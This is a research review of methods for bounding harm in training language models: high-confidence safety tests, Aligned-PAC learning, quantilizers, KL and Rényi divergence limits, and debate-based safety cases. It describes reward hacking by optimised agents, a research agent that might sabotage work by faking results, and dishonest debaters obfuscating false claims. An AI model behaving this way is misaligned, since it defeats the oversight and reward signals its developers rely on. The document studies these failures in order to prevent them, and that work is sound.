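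They trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, on the Alpaca instruction data and on the kind of preference data used for Safe RLHF. To check the guarantee, they ran the procedure 30 times with the smallest model, using 1,000 training examples per run and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the test and met the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 independent runs would all succeed only about 4 per cent of the time, so the result supports the promised rate. But because the test never had to reject a candidate, the experiment is better evidence for the pessimistic training than for the test's ability to catch an unsafe model.

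Chittepu and colleagues also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on the LLaMA model at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Both methods met the first three, but only HC-RLHF met the last two. They ran each comparison once.

GPT-4o mini then judged the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's LLaMA model more helpful in 55 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. For harmlessness, the figures were 46 and 29 per cent. A stricter limit should reduce harm, but it cannot raise the best attainable reward, so the gain in helpfulness probably came from another difference in training or from both methods stopping well short of their optimum.

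The theorem behind HC-RLHF assumes normally distributed cost estimates. Thomas and colleagues had warned against using such an assumption to turn a quasi-Seldonian algorithm into a Seldonian one when real data are only roughly normal. The assumption is easy to avoid if costs are bounded. Chittepu and colleagues show how to use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which with 4,000 test responses would add a margin of only 1.7 per cent of the full range of possible costs.

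The cost model is a more serious problem. Chittepu and colleagues fitted their cost model only to rankings, without the safe and unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a limit of 0 has no clear meaning. A language model could pass the test with high confidence while an unknown share of its responses are harmful.

A related method avoids the need for a zero point. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) starts from a dataset of preferences and a policy the user already has. Its algorithm limits the probability of returning a policy that is worse than the existing one under the true reward, which nobody observes. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than one about a learned score, but it protects only against a policy worse than the existing one. The experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models.

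### Aligned-PAC learning

A test of average cost uses one scorer and one distribution of prompts. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) instead propose judging a model against a large population of requirements. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard theory of when success on sampled examples carries over to new ones.

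Each requirement has three parts: a loss function ℓ, a distribution P of examples, and a threshold τ for the average loss. For a chatbot, one requirement might assign a loss of 1 to any response that reveals a home address, draw its prompts from questions about private individuals, and allow an average loss of 0.01. Another might concern drug doses, with its own prompts and threshold. The requirements themselves come from a distribution T, and the aim is to find a model h that minimises

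Pr over (ℓ, P, τ) from T of [ E over x from P of ℓ(h, x) > τ ].

This is the probability that the model violates a randomly drawn requirement. Once it meets a requirement, doing still better on it earns nothing.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate the benefit with self-driving cars. A network that learns to imitate human drivers can reduce its average loss by predicting routine driving on wide roads slightly better, even while it gets worse at rare hazards. If hazards have their own requirement, with their own examples, improvement on wide roads cannot make up for getting worse at hazards. As they acknowledge, constrained learning already used requirements of this form. They add to this by treating the requirements as a sample and asking whether a model that meets the ones it was trained on also meets new ones.

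They measure the difference with the *mis-alignment gap*. Let r_t(h) be the model's expected loss on requirement t, and let R(h; Q) be the average of max(r_t(h) − τ_t, 0)² when t comes from a distribution Q. The gap is

G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_train),

where T_train picks evenly among the training requirements. Suppose a model meets all its training requirements but exceeds the threshold by 0.5 on 4 per cent of the whole population. The gap is then 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. A small gap alone proves little, because a model that violates old and new requirements equally badly has a gap of zero.

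### How much testing the theorems require

Three of their theorems concern estimating the gap to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, when all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. The simplest method draws about 8 log(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements, tests each on 1/ε examples, and does the same for requirements drawn from the training set. The number of examples therefore grows as 1/ε³.

The method needs many examples per requirement because squaring a noisy average biases the result upwards. If each loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is 0.5, the true violation is zero, but with k examples the estimated squared violation averages 1/(8k). A multilevel method removes most of this bias with fewer examples. It tests most requirements on a few examples and corrects the result with a small number of thorough tests, so the total number of examples grows only as 1/ε². The remaining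 theorem is that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

At ε = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, the simple method needs about 70 million examples and 350,000 fresh requirements, which is more than anyone will write by hand. With the constants in the proof, the multilevel method needs about 440 million examples, so it has an advantage only at much finer accuracy.

A fourth theorem offers something more practical. It certifies that the model violates at most a fraction ε of requirements by more than a margin γ. The developer draws n fresh requirements, tests the model on k examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold on every one. Take ε = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

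- By Hoeffding's inequality, a requirement that the model violates by more than 0.1 will expose the violation with probability at least 1 − exp(−2k × 0.1²). With k = 35 this is just over one half.
- If the model violates more than 1 per cent of requirements by that much, each fresh requirement has at least a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it.
- The chance that it nevertheless passes on all 600 requirements is at most 4.9 per cent.

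The whole test takes 600 × 35 = 21,000 examples. The table shows how many examples stricter certificates would take at the same 95 per cent confidence.

| Largest share of requirements violated | Margin γ | Fresh requirements | Examples of each | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 600 | 35 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 600 | 139 | 83,400 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 600 | 3,466 | 2,079,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 5,992 | 35 | 209,720 |

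A margin of 0.1 is wide for safety. If a requirement allows harm in 1 per cent of responses, harm in 10 per cent would not count as a violation at that margin. For such requirements, the row with a margin of 0.01 is more relevant.

The small test can also reject good models. Suppose a model fails on 1 per cent of examples of every requirement, and the threshold is 5 per cent. With 35 examples per requirement, two failures exceed the threshold, so the model would on average fail about 29 of the 600 requirements and would almost never be accepted. Using 200 examples per requirement solves this. The theorem then needs only 306 requirements, or 61,200 examples in total, and the same model passes more than 99 per cent of the time. This looks like the better design, since good requirements are probably harder to obtain than examples.

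### Proxy-boosting

A test can reject a bad model but cannot produce a good one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore add a training method called proxy-boosting ("proxy" is their word for a requirement). It starts with equal weights on n training requirements and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model to minimise the weighted average of the losses.
2. Measure its loss on fresh examples of each requirement.
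3. Multiply each requirement's weight by exp(η × (measured loss − threshold)), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to add up to one.

The weights act much like Lagrange multipliers, since requirements that the models keep violating count for more in later rounds. The procedure returns all the models, and the system picks one at random for each use. The guarantee applies to the average over these random picks, so an individual model may violate some requirements badly.

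The proof assumes that a single model can meet almost every requirement with some slack γ, which is a strong form of Slater's condition. It also assumes a learner that comes within some ξ < γ of the lowest possible weighted loss in every round, whatever the weights. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present this as an assumption, and ordinary neural-network training is not known to satisfy it. If ρ = γ − ξ, then

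B ≥ 32 log((n + 1)/δ)/ρ²

rounds are enough for the collection to meet every training requirement with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 31,700 trained models. Part of the number comes from measuring each requirement on only one example per round. But even with perfect measurements, the more general form of their bound would ask for about 1,400. A developer could start each round from the previous model to save work, provided that every one of them still came close enough to the optimum.

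The theorem covers only the requirements used in training. The main question Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open is how many requirements a learner must see before it also satisfies the rest. Their validation theorems do not depend on the answer, which makes them the more useful half of the work.

### Objections to relying on the test

All these guarantees require the developer to settle on a model before testing it. In practice, a developer whose model fails will change it and try again, which brings back the problem of the 100 unsafe models. If the candidates are listed in advance, the Learn-Then-Test method, which *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes, can correct for the number tested. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests 20 settings at δ/20 each, which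 keeps the total error rate within δ. *C-SafeGen* (2026) applies the same principle to the settings of a system that guards a language model's output.

Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.05/20 only about doubles the number of error-free test cases needed to certify an error rate below 1 per cent, from 299 to 597. But this correction is not enough for a developer who studies the failures and retrains the model to avoid them. That developer needs new test data for every attempt and must still divide δ among the attempts.

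Even when a single test is run properly, a δ of 0.05 only limits how often unsafe models pass. It does not make a model that passes 95 per cent likely to be safe. Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, the test wrongly passes 5 per cent of those, and all ten safe ones pass. About five in six of the models that pass are then unsafe. The chance that a passing model is safe therefore depends on the quality of training, even though the test's error rate does not.

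The test also does not cover prompts from a different source, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

The hardest objection to answer is that the guarantee depends on how the requirements are chosen and weighted. Thomas and colleagues exclude from their framework any undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. Aligned-PAC learning allows for requirements that the model has not seen, but they must come from the distribution T, which somebody has to construct. A thousand near-copies of one requirement would add little. Suppose requirements about biological weapons make up one in a thousand of the population, and a model violates all of them but no others. It would pass the 600-requirement test about 55 per cent of the time, and the certificate would be correct, because the model violates far fewer than 1 per cent of requirements.

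Developers can guard against this case by testing the most serious harms separately or giving them more weight, since T does not have to match how often situations arise in use. That works only for harms that someone has listed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write requirements and look for missing ones by examining where candidate models fail, but they caution that the agent may share the model's blind spots. Adapting to the model's failures would also break the assumption of a fixed distribution, so the theorems that would certify the result do not cover the most promising way to find missing requirements.

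## The view that the model should stay close to a trusted one

Tests and cost models can cover only the harms that somebody has thought of. To avoid depending on a list of harms, other researchers start from a policy whose behaviour people already accept and limit how far optimisation may move the model away from it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that safety constraints only replace the hard problem of writing down the right reward with another hard problem, writing down the right constraints.

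Their traffic simulation shows the appeal of keeping the model close to a trusted one. A few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the designer rewards high average speed as a stand-in for short journeys. The trained cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. Few designers would think to prohibit this, but a limit on departures from human driving discourages it anyway, because human drivers hardly ever stop for good on a ramp.

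### The KL penalty as a constraint

Ordinary RLHF already contains such a limit, since a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence is equivalent to a cap on the divergence. A lower β corresponds to a higher cap. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, much as Safe RLHF adjusts λ. According to Lambert, KL was still the most popular way to restrain RLHF in 2026, while many other techniques disappear by the next model iteration.

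In practice, a penalty for departing from the trusted model can be harder to work with than a limit on departure. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tried a fixed penalty rate per token. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a rate high enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They instead built a network that cannot exceed a given limit.

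### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit, called quantilization, which applies to each action separately. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted distribution D by their score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks among those at random, in proportion to D. At q = 1 it imitates the trusted policy. As q shrinks, it gets closer to always picking the best-scoring action that the trusted policy might take.

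The guarantee has a short proof. Quantilization divides the probability of an action in the top fraction by q and reduces the probability of the others to zero. (An action that straddles the cut-off ends up in between.) So the new probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by any non-negative cost c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q.

Nobody has to know what c is. If the trusted policy causes a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand actions, even if the disastrous actions all rank in the top 1 per cent by score.

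Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better trade-off. If a strategy makes some action k times as likely as D does, all the hidden cost might lie in that action, and the expected cost would then be k times as high as under D. Among strategies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as D does, the quantilizer has the highest expected score.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) sets out the conditions for this guarantee. Hidden benefits must have an upper limit, because otherwise large benefits from ordinary actions could mask harms in the trusted policy's average, and a quantilizer might discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

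The bound also applies to one decision at a time, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and the trusted policy takes each one independently with a probability of one in a thousand. The disaster then happens once in a billion attempts. Quantilizing each step at q = 0.01 could make each step 100 times as likely, and the disaster a million times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans would limit the increase to a factor of 100.

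Best-of-N sampling draws N whole responses from the reference language model and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 100, a response's probability rises by a factor of at most 100, because it can be chosen only if it is drawn. Raising N does not always make the responses more useful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests with small Pythia models in which, when the scorer's errors mattered, the true reward peaked and then fell as N grew.

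Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards. In one, a simulated hopper earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise that reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from human play, beat the maximisers in all three games. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in the hopper game did substantially better than plain imitation. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in video pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

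### What a KL budget allows

A KL budget gives much weaker protection against rare disasters. Let ε be the probability of a disaster under the reference policy. The cheapest way to raise it to p is to scale all disastrous responses up by one factor and all others down by another, which costs

KL = p·ln(p/ε) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

With ε at one in a million and p = 0.76, the two terms are about 10.3 and −0.3. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows a one-in-a-million disaster to happen about 76 per cent of the time. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, and even a millionfold increase in a response's probability raises that logarithm by only 13.8 nats.

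Training will reach this worst case only if the reward model favours the disaster, but a small margin is enough. Under the formula for the best policy, the disaster's probability reaches 76 per cent if its reward exceeds that of every other response by about 15β, which is 1.5 points at β = 0.1, the coefficient in Safe RLHF. The quantilizer guarantees a rate of at most one in ten thousand. A KL budget would have to be about 0.00036 nats to guarantee the same rate, which leaves almost no room for training.

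The two limits belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, apply to RLHF. The divergence of order α is

D_α = ln(E_ref[(π/π_ref)^α]) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest value of π/π_ref. A 0.01-quantilizer with a clean cut-off has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, at every order, so 4.6 nats is a fair budget for comparing the orders.

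| Limit of 4.6 nats on | Equivalent limit | Highest possible rate of a one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (order 1) | KL ≤ 4.6 | 38% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | χ² ≤ 99 | 1% |
| Rényi divergence of infinite order | no response more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |

Some measures of distance are worse than KL. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends the theory of RLHF to a broad class of divergences, which includes total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some responses to others. A total-variation limit of 1 per cent allows 1 per cent of the model's responses to be ones the reference policy would never produce. A finite KL limit would at least rule those responses out. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total-variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward.

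### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL limit can also fail when the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues treat the learned reward as the sum of a response's true quality and an error. They prove that if the rewards of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target average reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

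Suppose a fraction 1/t³ of the reference model's responses score above t, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1 per cent of the time raises average reward by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. A policy that gives responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 times gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where a fraction e^(−t) of responses score above t, either policy would gain only about 10 points and diverge by about 10 nats.

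Almost all the other responses stay as they were, so if true quality is light-tailed, average quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The formula for the best policy also fails here, because the number that should make the probabilities add up to one is infinite for every β.

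Quantilizers are partly affected too. Kwa and colleagues also consider picking at random from responses that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the chosen responses falls back to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. The cap on disasters still holds, but the extra risk it allows brings almost no improvement in quality.

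Another theorem shows that weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit. This result can fail without independence. For example, errors might average zero at every level of quality but be large only for mediocre responses. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre responses whose errors inflate their scores, so choosing by score cannot raise quality much above mediocre.

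Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found little sign of them. The larger model's scores for 16,000 generated texts were roughly normal. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one about 1.9 points above the average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of divergence from the trusted model and raise the average score by only 0.02 points. These results are reassuring about those two models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Developers can also rule out the problem by bounding the reward, but this can distort the goal. For example, a trading agent whose profits and losses count only up to a limit has no reason to stop a loss from growing past that limit.

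Zhang and colleagues reply that the problem is KL, not limits on distance in general. The policy that gained 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. They prove that a Rényi limit keeps the average reward finite for heavy-tailed rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some θ > 0. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order limits also kept the learned reward in closer agreement with a trusted one than KL did. But the theorem bounds only how far the score can inflate and does not show that quality improves.

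### Chi-squared limits and correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a theorem about true reward. It assumes that the *proxy*, the learned or hand-written reward, has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the actions the reference policy takes. It also assumes that the trained policy takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes.

The proof rests on a general fact about chi-squared divergence. Changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the reference policy. Measure both rewards in their own standard deviations. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times some noise that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The noise can contribute at most √(1 − r²)·√χ² to the proxy's improvement, so the rest must be real:

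true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r.

Suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 1. If the proxy improves by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the proxy improves by 0.6 or less, the bound does not guarantee any improvement. Developers can estimate the bound for the policy they have, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find a policy with a positive bound.

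In a 2026 follow-up, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticise this guarantee as weak in the worst case. They train against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation, and derive the bound

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²),

where g is the proxy gain. In the example, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.46. Both bounds become positive at the same point, g = √((1 − r²)·χ²), so the newer one certifies larger improvements but not more of them. In five test environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the earlier method. Liu and colleagues also point out that a correlation says nothing about actions the reference policy never takes, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

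In practice, r is also hard to measure. A one-in-a-million disaster has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing among 10,000 sampled responses. If the sample misses it and the proxy is otherwise accurate, the measured correlation will be close to 1 and the formula will give almost no penalty. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes the same problem for automated judges, which can agree with the true reward on typical responses but overrate a few rare ones. On a clinical-notes task and a sycophancy task, correcting the judge with samples from the current model did not eliminate reward hacking, but using samples chosen to include the kinds of response that optimisation would favour reduced it.

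That result suggests building caution into the reward itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar responses. Policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but policies trained on the pessimistic model did better without it. Staying close to a trusted policy may therefore partly substitute for a reward model that is properly cautious about unfamiliar responses.

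Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on RLHF, using a larger reward model as a substitute for the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The score was 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the best KL penalty, a difference smaller than the typical variation between the KL runs.

The choice of what to limit mattered more in some of Laidlaw and colleagues' other environments. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. No policy improved on the reference when they limited only the choice of action in each situation, but when they limited the distribution of situations and actions together, the best policy came close to one trained on the true reward.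 The two limits are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they differ for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

### When the trusted policy is an imitation

Each of these limits is only as good as the reference policy, which in RLHF is usually a model trained to imitate text or demonstrations. Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates.

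Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it once in a thousand times. Imitation training barely penalises this, since KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.001. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite because the agent sometimes does what people never do. A 0.01-quantilizer built on this imitator could take the action 10 per cent of the time.

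Their main theorem shows that an ideal imitator has this weakness too. The imitator assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people act, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. One hypothesis is that people will carry on as before. Another is that they will carry on until some event E first occurs and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Data from before E cannot be used to distinguish the two. If the second program is Δ bits longer, the imitator gives this kind of switch at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight. After E, the agent can therefore pursue near-maximal reward for the rest of its existence while its total divergence from the imitator is no more than Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

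More training data hardly helps. More of the simple events will have occurred, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result is worrying only if near-maximal reward is harmful and the agent can find a strategy that achieves it. Because the result concerns an imitator that no computer could run, Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model.

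One experiment used the language model Mixtral to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines and earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. An empty reply was rated neutral and earned half the reward. When the agent could diverge from Mixtral by 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time.

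A likelihood ratio of e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's conversations over the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time. When the conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, silence was at least as common, although the divergence per token had fallen. Developers should therefore monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, unlikely behaviour, but both models were too weak to test the rest of the theorem.

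The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which considers every plausible hypothesis about how the trusted people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns it. If the true hypothesis is among them, an agent within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator is also within that divergence of the trusted people. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Even a perfect version would reliably exclude only what the trusted people would never do, since a KL limit of 10 nats still allows a one-in-a-million action to reach a probability of 76 per cent.

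### Aiming for a target

A related idea is to replace the maximiser with a *satisficer*, which accepts any option that scores above a threshold. A well-known objection is that a satisficer might build a powerful maximiser, since that is an effective way to pass almost any threshold. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if doing so is rare in the trusted distribution.

Some researchers go further and design agents that make the expected total of some quantity exactly equal a target. Such an agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each situation. If the target lies between them, the agent picks one action that would undershoot it and one that would overshoot it, then randomises between the two so that the expected total equals the target. It then adjusts the target for the next situation and repeats the process. In a task of finite length,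 this method provably hits the target if the agent's model of the world is correct.

An agent can hit a target average and still be unsafe. If it must keep a greenhouse at an average of 20 degrees, it could hold it at 0 degrees half the time and at 40 the other half. But many policies usually hit the same target, whereas few achieve the maximum, so the agent can choose among those that hit the target by another criterion without giving up any of its goal. Safety has to come from that criterion, which could be low variability or closeness to a trusted policy.

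### The cost in ability

Staying close to a trusted policy also limits what the model can do. Suppose the reference model solves a certain problem once in a thousand attempts. To solve it reliably, the new model must be allowed to make some responses about 1,000 times as likely, which also allows a one-in-a-million disaster to happen once in a thousand attempts. If the reference model succeeds only once in a billion attempts, the bound on the disaster rate exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. In general, the bound is the reference model's disaster rate divided by its success rate. The guarantee is therefore weakest on tasks that the reference model rarely solves, which are where developers most want new ability.

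Developers can at least use data to decide how much ability to give up. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy to calibrate how far an untested policy may depart from it, so that the expected loss stays within a limit the user chooses. The guarantee holds for finite samples and any bounded loss. But the user must supply a measurable loss, so this method again protects only against harms that somebody has specified.

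Cohen and colleagues accept that keeping an agent from radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman intelligence, and that the agent they designed sometimes has to ask for help instead of acting. Their stated aim is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

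## The view that training can be set up so that its optimum is honest

People often cannot reliably judge answers to tasks that a trusted model rarely solves, so a cost model fitted to their judgements would reproduce their mistakes. Some researchers therefore try to change what training rewards so that the best-scoring model is honest and training needs no separate safety constraint.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out a programme of this kind in May 2025. It concentrates on honesty because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and because people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm. The team is looking for *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that a training process with enough resources (good human data, training time, network capacity) will produce a model that meets some specification. Such a proof usually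 allows a small error rate ε.

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau presents an asymptotic guarantee as a middle way between testing, which leaves gaps, and a full proof that a given model never misbehaves on any input, which seems out of reach. The guarantee is a proof about the optimum of training, and experiments then have to show that training reached it.

### The debate game

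The most developed proposal is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. Suppose the first system has written a large change to a program, and the second objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes one step, and the argument narrows to which version of a library is installed, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the program.

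Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe how a developer might build a safety argument on this game. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The developer has to defend four claims:

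1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below ε.
4. In this setting, a system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

In an approximate global equilibrium, neither debater can gain more than a small amount by switching to any other policy. This is a much stronger condition than a local equilibrium, where small changes to the weights bring no gain. Flat reward curves are evidence only of a local equilibrium.

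The argument for the second claim is indirect, because nobody can check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure that explores the whole tree of possible arguments and counterarguments, with a judge ruling on every branch. They suppose that this procedure would usually find the truth, but it would be far too large to run. A debate follows a single branch. If both debaters anticipate how each line of argument would end, that branch should give the same verdict as the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which moves were best. Honesty is then the winning policy, because a false answer would lose to a good opponent.

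### Why single errors must be tolerable

Training continues during use so that the system does not drift away from equilibrium as its tasks change. Suppose one decision can do at most m units of damage and the developers retrain after every k decisions. The total damage over T decisions grows at most in proportion to mk√T + mεT. The average damage per decision from drift shrinks as T grows, but the average from remaining errors can stay at mε. If a single decision could be catastrophic, retraining afterwards would be too late.

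The setting therefore has to be one where causing harm takes many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per run and 0.1 per cent of them are bad, an average of two per run. That is tolerable if effective sabotage would take ten, but the same average could mean that one run in 1,000 consists entirely of bad actions. UK AISI recognises that learning theory treats errors as randomly distributed, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might choose where to make them.

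Buhl and colleagues add a check on the finished paper. The developers use the paper only if it passes several separate debates. If five debates are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of passing a false paper, the chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000. However, if the judges all overlook the same errors, five debates may be no better than one.

The safety case also rests on these assumptions:

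- **Exploration.** The debaters try enough strategies in training to find the ones that earn high rewards.
- **Stability.** Small errors about the parts of an argument do not change its conclusion.
- **Good judges.** Human judges, or models that imitate them, have no large systematic errors on the questions they decide. Random errors should average out.
- **Arguable truths.** Debaters can defend true answers step by step. Research judgement that comes from long experience may not fit this form.

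If judges see only the last step of each branch, a debater might also mislead them by using the same word in different senses in different branches. Every step would then look sound even though the whole argument is invalid.

### Obfuscated arguments

Early versions of debate had a more basic flaw, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it appeared in experiments. A dishonest debater could split a false claim into parts so that both sides knew one part was wrong but neither could find it.

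Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts that each one contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one assertion is false, but not which, and has to pick one to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into ten again. With q parts per round and d rounds, challenging at random exposes the lie about once in q^d debates.

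Prover–estimator debate gives the two sides different jobs. The *prover* answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The *estimator* only assigns probabilities, and the prover then chooses which subclaim to examine next. In each round:

1. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover offers subclaims that would settle the claim, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
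3. Those probabilities imply a new probability for the claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference; a wrong prediction costs the same amount.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probability.

In the factoring example, suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can report this and give each range a 10 per cent chance of being the one. These probabilities are consistent with its estimate that the original claim is false. The prover cannot predict whether 10 per cent is too high or too low for any range it picks, so it gains nothing on average. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because reasonable probabilities for its location are enough.

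### The cost of the solution

The estimator can also use such uncertainty against an honest prover. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on every one, a dishonest estimator can reject the conclusion by giving each subclaim only a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover then has to win by exposing small errors in the estimator's probabilities.

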